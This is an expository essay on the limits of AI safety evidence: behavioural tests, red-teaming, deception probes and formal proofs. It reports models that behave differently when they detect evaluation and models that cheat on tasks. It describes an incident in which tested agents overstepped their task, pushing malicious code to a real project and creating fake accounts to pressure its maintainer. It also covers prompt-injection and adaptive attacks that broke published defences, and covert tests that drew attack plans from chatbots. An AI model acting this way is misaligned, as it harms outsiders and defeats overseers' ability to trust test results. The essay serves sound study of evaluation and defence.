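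The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Two policies can agree on every tested input and differ on an untested one even if neither responds to clues. Clues make this problem harder to solve by testing more widely. The vendor could test its tool on every set of notes the hospital will ever produce, but if every test began with the same standard instructions, the model could still behave one way after those instructions and another way on the wards.

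Tests are still useful despite the theorem, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges. A test rules out every disposition that would have made the model fail, and good behaviour does not imply that a model is deceiving anyone. But the test cannot show which of the remaining dispositions the model has. To judge that, people need some other reason to think one more likely than another, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

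A model can easily learn a policy that depends on recognising a test. Santos-Grueiro trained a small model called Chameleon on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was in ordinary use, and it did this without error on new questions. The experiment was a response to the objection that training favours simple policies and would seldom produce one like this. However, it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a policy, because the training examples spelled the policy out.

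Chameleon's second policy was also very hard to find. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions for ordinary use, the model gave the "comply" answer in only one of 1,440 cases, and in most of the others it gave no valid answer. A tester who did not know the original wording would almost certainly have missed the "comply" policy, as with the backdoored models that respond only to a particular trigger.

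A second result in the paper gives testers something to aim for. Let R be the setting (test or use), Z everything the model can observe, and V the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour. Then

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

where I is mutual information, as in the definition of unlearning. If nothing the model observes distinguishes tests from use, I is zero and the model has to behave the same way in both.

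Suppose that tests and use are equally common, and that the best possible guess about whether the model is being tested, based on everything it observes, would be right 55 per cent of the time. The rate of any behaviour can then differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and use. This limit is more reassuring about common behaviour than about rare behaviour, because a tool that never invented a finding in its tests could still do so in a tenth of real summaries.

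### What training changes

Training can both reduce bad behaviour in tests and increase evaluation awareness. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about principles before acting. The principles forbade covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. Across 26 kinds of test that the training had not covered, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

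But after the training, the model's written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and that reducing it made them more common. They could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement. If it did, some of the improvement would disappear in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

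The way a developer trains a model also affects the second premise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model at Anthropic on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The model's score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not. The training was so similar to the test that the test was no longer good evidence about anything else. This is a milder form of the problem that arises when developers select models by their results on a check.

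Other training generalised much further. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. Good behaviour on a test is therefore better evidence of a disposition if the training cases looked nothing like the test cases. The committee could ask the vendor how similar they were.

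A model may also learn to please whoever is scoring it. In reinforcement learning, a grader decides which outputs to reward, and the model may learn either to do what its users and developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. These two dispositions look the same as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to distinguish dispositions that look the same in the usual tests. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. This is a practical response to the non-identifiability theorem, because testers can construct a case where the dispositions would lead to different behaviour.

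The training run in that experiment included no safety training, so the finding may not hold for models that people use. But a model with this tendency could do very well in any evaluation that resembles a graded exercise and behave differently when nobody is grading it.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Some of the models under test had been acting against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI counted 19 actions outside the intended scope in 122 runs involving seven models, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

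The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and had turned off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) reports that nobody came to harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe.

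AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. According to Cyber Daily, it said afterwards that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers had therefore relied on a disposition they had not checked. AISI also said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. That partly explains the behaviour, but ordinary users also give models impossible tasks.

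An earlier AISI evaluation shows how to word a result so that an incident like this does not contradict it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed instances of research sabotage, a claim limited to one kind of behaviour and to what the testers could confirm. A broader claim that leading models respect the limits of their tasks would have been wrong by July.

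### Right answers and wrong actions

AISI then replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access. Software for long tasks regularly replaces a model's history with a summary, so Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

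After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 would have passed an evaluation that consisted of asking it what was right. Its answers were mostly correct, but they were poor evidence of what it would do during a long, difficult task. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

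AISI's explanation is that Mythos 5 engages in a kind of motivated reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call their evidence about the cause indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. They also had to rely on its written reasoning.

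In the incident, Mythos 5 behaved badly while describing its targets as simulated parts of a test. AISI therefore distinguishes two kinds of evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave better than it would in use, so the test understates the risk. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may instead behave worse, so the test overstates the risk. Because Mythos 5's targets were in fact real, AISI advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

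### Two models that never attacked

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main stated reason for not doing so |
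|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical barriers |

The last two rows are a real case of two models with apparently different dispositions getting the same test score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it had met or expected practical obstacles, and in some runs it had already developed and tested an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like this could attack more often where attacking is easier. This is plausible, because the attack rate rose from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

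Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, which is better evidence of restraint. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs, though it identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. AISI does not think it can confidently credit the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the change.

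GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the simulation's tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Even so, its attacks were outside the scope of its assigned task.

### What a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent covers

Because some behaviour is rare, buyers may prefer a rate to a simple pass. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of its runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

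The wide gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is good evidence that the first model cheats much less than the last in these scenarios, which is useful to someone choosing between them for similar work. The 0.8 per cent figure is harder to apply elsewhere because it is an average. If the scenarios counted equally, a model could reach it by cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or by cheating in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating at 25 times the average rate.

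Running the same 25 scenarios more times would make the figure more precise but not more general. If the 25 were a random sample of everything customers do, and a model cheated in none of them, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the model cheats in at most about 11 per cent of situations. Even that limit is optimistic, because testers choose their scenarios instead of sampling them at random.

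Cheating on a task is also only one kind of misconduct. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI tested an earlier version of GPT-6 Astra than the one on Gray Swan's tracker, and the tests measured different things, so the two results are compatible. A low cheating rate is not a reason to assume that a model won't harm third parties.

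### Looking inside the model

If two dispositions can produce the same behaviour, testers might still tell them apart by looking at how the model produces it. In the lava example, the second policy has to measure how dense the guardrails are and compare that with a threshold. An inspector who could see that calculation would know that the policy depended on guardrails, even if it had never fallen into the lava. Santos-Grueiro argues for adding internal evidence to the test record for this reason, but does not claim that current tools can guarantee anything.

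Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of an ability. But a model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that has none, so they object to using those tests to claim that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, as some laws now encourage developers to do.

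Their main proposal is to add linear probes to the evidence. To build one for deception, researchers record a model's activations during responses they know to be honest and responses they know to be deceptive. They then choose a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*w* · *x* + *b*

is high for the activations *x* of a deceptive response and low for those of an honest one. The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

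Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which such probes scored a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time (an area under the curve of 0.96 to 0.999). At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. Seth and Sankarapu also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools, which are used to study a model's internal workings, were much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to its data. That comparison is less clear, because access to the data may have helped as much as the tools.

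They do not want regulators to rely on a probe alone. Under their pilot scheme, a developer would also show that altering certain internal components changes the behaviour, and that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training and not before. An outside verifier would repeat the analysis on secure hardware, without seeing the weights, and publish the result even if unfavourable. They think probes and smaller versions of the component test are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full scheme is not yet feasible for the largest models.

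### A good probe and an honest model

The figures for these probes show that they detect the kinds of deception researchers tested them on. To conclude that a model does not deceive in any way, a reader also has to assume that any deception it engages in would look similar, internally, to the known examples.

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of known deceptive responses and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. If it does not flag a response of a familiar kind, the odds that the response is deceptive fall by a factor of about 20 (0.99/0.05). But if the probe catches only 10 per cent of some unfamiliar kind of deception, the absence of a flag reduces the odds of that kind by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). The published accuracy is the same in both cases, and nobody can measure the second detection rate without examples of the unfamiliar kind. The method for detecting sandbagging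 had this weakness, and it failed when a model underperformed by a different mechanism.

Some bad dispositions may not involve the kind of deception that a probe looks for. If Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, a probe trained on deliberate lies might not have responded to its statements about the maintainer. GPT-5.5's reasoning openly described the practical obstacles that stopped it from attacking.

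Seth and Sankarapu call this objection, that their proposal risks replacing one fragile claim with another, the strongest argument against it. They warn that people may come to treat a reproduced probe as a verified property, and that developers could train a model to give the expected probe result without making it any safer. They therefore require all three kinds of evidence to agree, much as psychologists look for several independent signs that a test measures what it should. This helps against the weaknesses of a single method, but less so if all three analyses start from the same examples of misbehaviour, since they could then all miss the same unfamiliar kind.

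The pilot scheme is also narrower than the problem it is meant to address. Participating developers must make a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in this context", such as refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Verifiers can check such a claim on a set of test cases. The claim "the model has no hidden objectives" does not have that form, so the scheme would not test it directly.

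Researchers can find out how far a probe generalises by leaving one kind of deception out of its training and then testing the probe on that kind. If the probe still detects it, then a negative result on another model is somewhat better evidence that the model isn't deceptive in ways nobody has yet produced. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, pilot studies showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

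## Surviving a red team and being robust

A model with good dispositions can still do harm if someone tricks it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a referral letter. In a jailbreak, the users themselves try to make the model break its developer's rules.

According to the vendor's red-team summary, specialists tried 500 letters with hidden instructions and none worked. The purchasing committee concludes that the tool is robust, meaning it keeps behaving acceptably under a stated range of attacks. To reach that conclusion, the committee has to assume that nobody who attacks the hospital will do better than the specialists did.

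### Averages and worst cases

The summary directly supports only the claim that 500 particular letters failed. A claim about kinds of attack needs more information. If all 500 letters hid the instruction in typed text, they give little evidence about instructions hidden in a scanned image. A set of 50 varied letters might have covered more kinds of attack.

A failure rate is a different claim again. Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds. If attacks reach the hospital at random from some distribution D, the failure rate is the average

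E[*s*(*a*)], where *a* comes from D

Robustness against an opponent who adapts depends on the maximum,

max *s*(*a*), over every attack *a* that the opponent can find and afford

Suppose one letter in 10,000 works every time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.01 per cent and the maximum is 100 per cent. A hospital that received these letters at random would rarely see a failure, but an opponent who found the one that works would keep sending it.

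One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a proof has to cover every attack in a defined set, which is the aim of certified robustness.

### The rule of three

The calculation for the vendor's 10,000 clean summaries has a short general form. When *n* independent tests all pass, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate *p* is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

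*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, shows how much the choice of *n* matters. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, users no longer approve each action, and a classifier reviews the actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

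If all 720 runs are independent, the upper limit is 3/720, or about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of one scenario may well succeed or fail together. If they always do, only the 72 scenarios count as independent, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4 per cent.

The right figure probably lies between the two. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, 720 runs are equivalent to roughly 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is about 131 independent runs, and the limit is about 2.3 per cent.

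Both limits treat the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that users will face, so neither covers new kinds of attack. The attacks were also tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than to the models and classifier tested. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, responded the next day that he would like more independent confirmation.

On 26 August an outside researcher, Rehberger, reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* success rates of 60 to 80 per cent against Opus 5 in auto mode, in sets of only five runs. Three successes in five are consistent with a true rate from about 15 to 95 per cent, but even 15 per cent is far above both limits. The two results are still compatible because they concern different attacks.

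### Three failure rates for one safeguard

Anthropic's page also reports two other tests of auto mode, and the failure rate depends heavily on the inputs the testers used.

| Test | What auto mode faced | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human reviewers | A clearly dangerous command, in each of 1,053 sessions | 11% |
| Apollo Research's red team, after repairs | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |
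| Trajectory Labs | Hidden instructions in material the agent reads | 0% |

The first two tests presented the classifier directly with a dangerous action. In the third, the model could ignore the hidden instruction, and it nearly always did, leaving the classifier nothing to block. With the permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. The third test's clean result is therefore good evidence that these models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence about the classifier.

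The attacks were strong enough that 5.83 per cent of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar review mode. A buyer can learn more from a clean result when the same attacks have succeeded against another system.

Anthropic's main claim was also only that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user approving actions by hand, which is weaker than a claim of robustness. The human reviewers in the first test stopped only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, though they may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is still large enough to make the comparison convincing for commands like these. Anthropic accepts that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

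### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. Testers can learn more by also measuring how close each test came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so testers with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, even if that answer never appears. They can then rank the queries by that chance and extrapolate the trend among the riskiest ones.

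Suppose 1,000 test queries give the first three rows of this table.

| Chance of a harmful answer | Share of queries with at least that chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | Measured |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Extrapolated |

Queries become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in their chance of producing a harmful answer. The test would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But if the pattern continues, a service that handles ten million queries will receive about ten that each have at least a 10 per cent chance of producing one.

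*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested forecasts of this type on harmful outputs about 19 substances. For each substance, the researchers drew 1,000 random test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast how often queries in a larger deployment would cross thresholds of 10 to 90 per cent. The forecasts worked well for behaviours that had not appeared in the test sets.

The forecasts depended on the assumed shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that describes the riskiest queries. One method assumed a Gumbel tail, a form from extreme value statistics, and another assumed that the scores follow a log-normal distribution. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the risk of the riskiest queries, which made it severely underestimate how often the behaviour would occur.

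Any such method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the trend continues beyond the data. An opponent who searches for the worst query breaks the first assumption, because they choose queries instead of sampling them at random. A backdoor can break the second, because the model might show no worrying trend in tests that never include the trigger. The measured output must also be a good proxy for the harm. The researchers scored the probability of a keyword that suggests a harmful answer, because the probability of any complete answer is tiny, but a model can use that keyword in a useless or harmless answer.

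### Defences under adaptive attack

Researchers learned early how much an adaptive attacker matters when they tried to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong label. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner among its evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. It also cites the paper for the principle that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong adaptive attackers.

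According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers working on language models had largely forgotten to test defences against attackers who adapt to them. They often used fixed collections of old attacks, or general attack programs that they hadn't adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

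Two of the defences aim to keep a model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues first tried the fixed attacks supplied with a benchmark and saw success rates as low as 1 per cent. Their adaptive attack then succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. The comparison is particularly clear because the same researchers used the same benchmark and changed only the attack. An online competition with over 500 participants produced another 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

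Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, whereas a product can combine several, as auto mode does by scanning incoming material and reviewing actions. They warn that the rates are not comparable between defences because the benchmarks differ. They also used plenty of computing power and deliberately did not assess how hard each defence was to break. Their results therefore refute the claim that these defences are robust, but do not show what an attacker with little time and computing power could achieve.

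They also found that algorithms that need little compute break image defences more reliably than any person can, while skilled people still regularly succeed against language models where the algorithms fail. If a vendor's red team consisted only of a program, its failure to find an attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

### Refusals and harm prevented

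Many red-team reports count how often a model refuses a harmful request. The amount of harm that a safeguard prevents is a different quantity:

P(harm without the safeguard) − P(harm with it)

A refusal reduces the second probability only if the person gives up, or cannot get the same help by asking again or going elsewhere. It may also prevent no harm because none was likely. For example, if the hospital's tool refuses to summarise the notes of a patient who took an overdose, it only delays the patient's care.

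In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two attack-planning scenarios and tested it once. Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) describes how the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI, started with prepared prompts from published sources, and adapted their questions to each system's answers after those prompts failed on all four platforms. It adds that they planned to end a test when they had potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

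All four platforms' safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, and every platform would have had a perfect record if investigators had stopped after the prepared prompts. But investigators obtained information they judged viable for planning an attack from each platform in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). They checked the information through their own research and interviews with experts.

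The result also depends on whether testers count answers or outcomes. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and told GAO that three, or about 1 per cent, fell short of its current policy. GAO counted outcomes, and ChatGPT failed its only test. A few bad answers can be enough to cause harm, and a series of answers that each look acceptable can be harmful together.

Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if the platforms and scenarios were interchangeable, four successes out of four would rule out only rates below about 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. GAO did not disclose which platform produced which result, so readers cannot use the tests to rank the companies. The companies told GAO that they have improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

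GAO also used "viable" in a limited sense, to mean that someone could probably carry out a plan based on the information. Safety and time constraints kept investigators from verifying every step. The information was not new, but GAO found that the platforms could turn it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. The tests therefore show that refusals did not keep the information from a persistent user. They do not measure how much harm the safeguards prevent, because that also depends on how many people give up after a refusal and what the others could do without AI.

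### Repairs and the effort needed to break a system

Red-teamers could fairly reply that their job is to find faults so that developers can fix them, and that nobody should expect them to certify robustness. In its work on auto mode, for example, Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

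Testing on unseen attacks helps catch repairs that work only against the known ones, like the repaired gates that failed on newly broken work. But Apollo supplied both sets of attacks, so the second may miss the same weaknesses as the first.

Red-teamers usually find more with better access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal safety monitors, to help test protections against biological misuse. Anthropic gave US and British government researchers access to its jailbreak-detection classifier and to its models at several stages of development. A fault that takes this much access to find may be out of reach for most attackers, but it is still worth fixing.

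Complete robustness may also be the wrong standard. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Buyers could instead ask how much effort it takes to break a system. Cryptographers already accept this kind of security, since many systems are safe only as long as breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept the principle, but point out that an attack that takes a few days on rented processors is far easier than that.

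The rule of three works for time as well as for separate tests. Suppose a red team spends 300 hours on the hospital's tool without breaking it, and that its chance of success in each hour is constant. The 95 per cent upper limit on that chance is then 3/300, or 1 per cent an hour. At that rate, a similar team would have about a one in three chance of breaking the tool in a 40-hour week. The chance may not be constant, since a team may speed up as it learns about the system or slow down as it runs out of ideas.

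The 300 hours mean little unless the vendor also reports who the attackers were, what access and budget they had, and what counted as success. Five experts with the model's weights and a large computing budget are a much harder test than five novices typing into a website. GAO provided much of this information. Its investigators took less than 12 hours per platform using common bypass techniques, and it cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and paid for higher usage limits on three of the platforms.

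Effort-to-break usually describes the first successful attack, and later ones can take much less effort. If an expert spends 300 hours finding a letter that fools the hospital's tool and then publishes it, the next attacker only has to copy it. The vendor would have to measure the effort again after each disclosure and each repair.

The hospital can also limit what a successful attack could do. Willison suggests running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker triggered them. If the summary tool can open only the record it is summarising, a hidden instruction in a referral letter can't make it copy out another patient's.

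## A formal proof or certificate and safety in use

Suppose the vendor puts a gate between the summary tool's language model and the hospital's records. The gate is a small program that refuses every request for a record other than the current patient's. Testers could send it a million requests. The vendor could also offer a formal proof that the gate never releases the wrong record, written precisely enough for another program to check every step. The proof would be much stronger evidence than the tests, but the purchasing committee could still take it to mean more than it does.

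### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof about software has the form

assumptions and model of the program ⇒ specification

The model is a mathematical description of what the program does. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do. In this case, every record released during a session must carry the patient number the doctor selected. The assumptions cover everything else, such as the database returning the record that matches the requested number.

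To cover every possible sequence of requests, the vendor looks for an invariant, a property that stays true throughout the run. Here it could be "every record released so far carries the selected number". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, set out what the vendor then has to show:

- The invariant is true at the start. The gate has not yet released anything.
- Every step keeps it true. The code compares the two numbers before it releases a record.
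- It rules out the violation. If every released record carries the selected number, none carries another.

By induction, the specification holds after any number of requests. The vendor does not have to list the requests or know anything about the language model that sends them.

The committee needs further premises to conclude that patients' records are private. According to Kang and Kim, a proof of safety applies to a deployed system only if the proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, the underlying mathematics is consistent, the formal definitions mean what people intended, and the model matches the deployed system. The proof does not establish any of these conditions. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired several faults that could have let it accept an invalid proof. But a hospital is more likely to have given two patients the same number, or to have left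 the tool a route to the records that bypasses the gate, than to have relied on an invalid proof.

### The formal meaning of "safety"

In formal verification, a safety property means that some stated bad event never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definition. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such runs. Let σᵢ be the first *i* states of the run. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some *i* such that

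σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

In other words, a violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

The bad event that a safety property rules out need not harm anyone. In first-come-first-served, one of Alpern and Schneider's examples, the bad event is serving a later request before an earlier one. Serious harm can also occur without violating the stated property. The gate's proof covers only patient numbers, so the tool can satisfy the proven property and still omit a penicillin allergy.

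A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. A gate that refused all requests would meet its specification, but the hospital would get no summaries. To rule this out, the vendor needs a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because "a summary arrives within two hours" fails at a definite moment.

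### Why tests can refute such a claim but not prove it

Let Viol(P, *x*, *s*) mean that program P, given input *x*, produces a violation within *s* steps. Kang and Kim write the claim that P is safe as

∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(P, *x*, *s*)

or "for every input and every number of steps, there is no violation". One failed test refutes this. A passed test establishes it for one input and one number of steps, and the million requests leave all the others open. Checking every state of a real computer would settle the matter, since its memory is finite, but *n* bits of memory have 2^*n* possible states. With only 300 bits, that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

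*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program whose safety no amount of testing can settle. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with it.

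Alan Turing's work on undecidability implies that no single procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. A particular program may still be provably safe, although people sometimes conclude from Turing's result that proving software safe is hopeless. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are mostly constructed deliberately. Kang and Kim advise engineers to design a system so that a proof exists before they deploy it, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

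A proof covers inputs more completely than any other check. While its assumptions hold, no input can make the gate violate its specification, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A red team has to worry about attackers who adapt, but changing the input doesn't help them against a proof, so they look for a false assumption instead.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a security protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, the laptop and router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption method is secure. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that for more than a decade nobody found an attack other than guessing the password.

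Vanhoef and Piessens then found one. The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message, and numbers its encrypted packets from zero. If the router gets no reply, it sends the third message again, and the laptop reinstalls the key and restarts the numbering. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the laptop encrypt two packets with the same key and the same number. The encryption combines each message *m* with a stream of bits *k* that depends only on the key and the number, so the two encrypted packets are

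*c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*

where ⊕ compares bits and gives 1 if they differ. An attacker who can guess the first message computes *k* = *c*₁ ⊕ *m*₁ and then reads the second, *m*₂ = *c*₂ ⊕ *k*.

Both proofs were still correct. The handshake proof ruled out revealing the key or impersonating the router in the handshake, and the attack does neither. But the model behind that proof did not include installing the key, and the encryption is secure only if the laptop never repeats a number with the same key. Neither proof covered how the handshake and the encryption fitted together.

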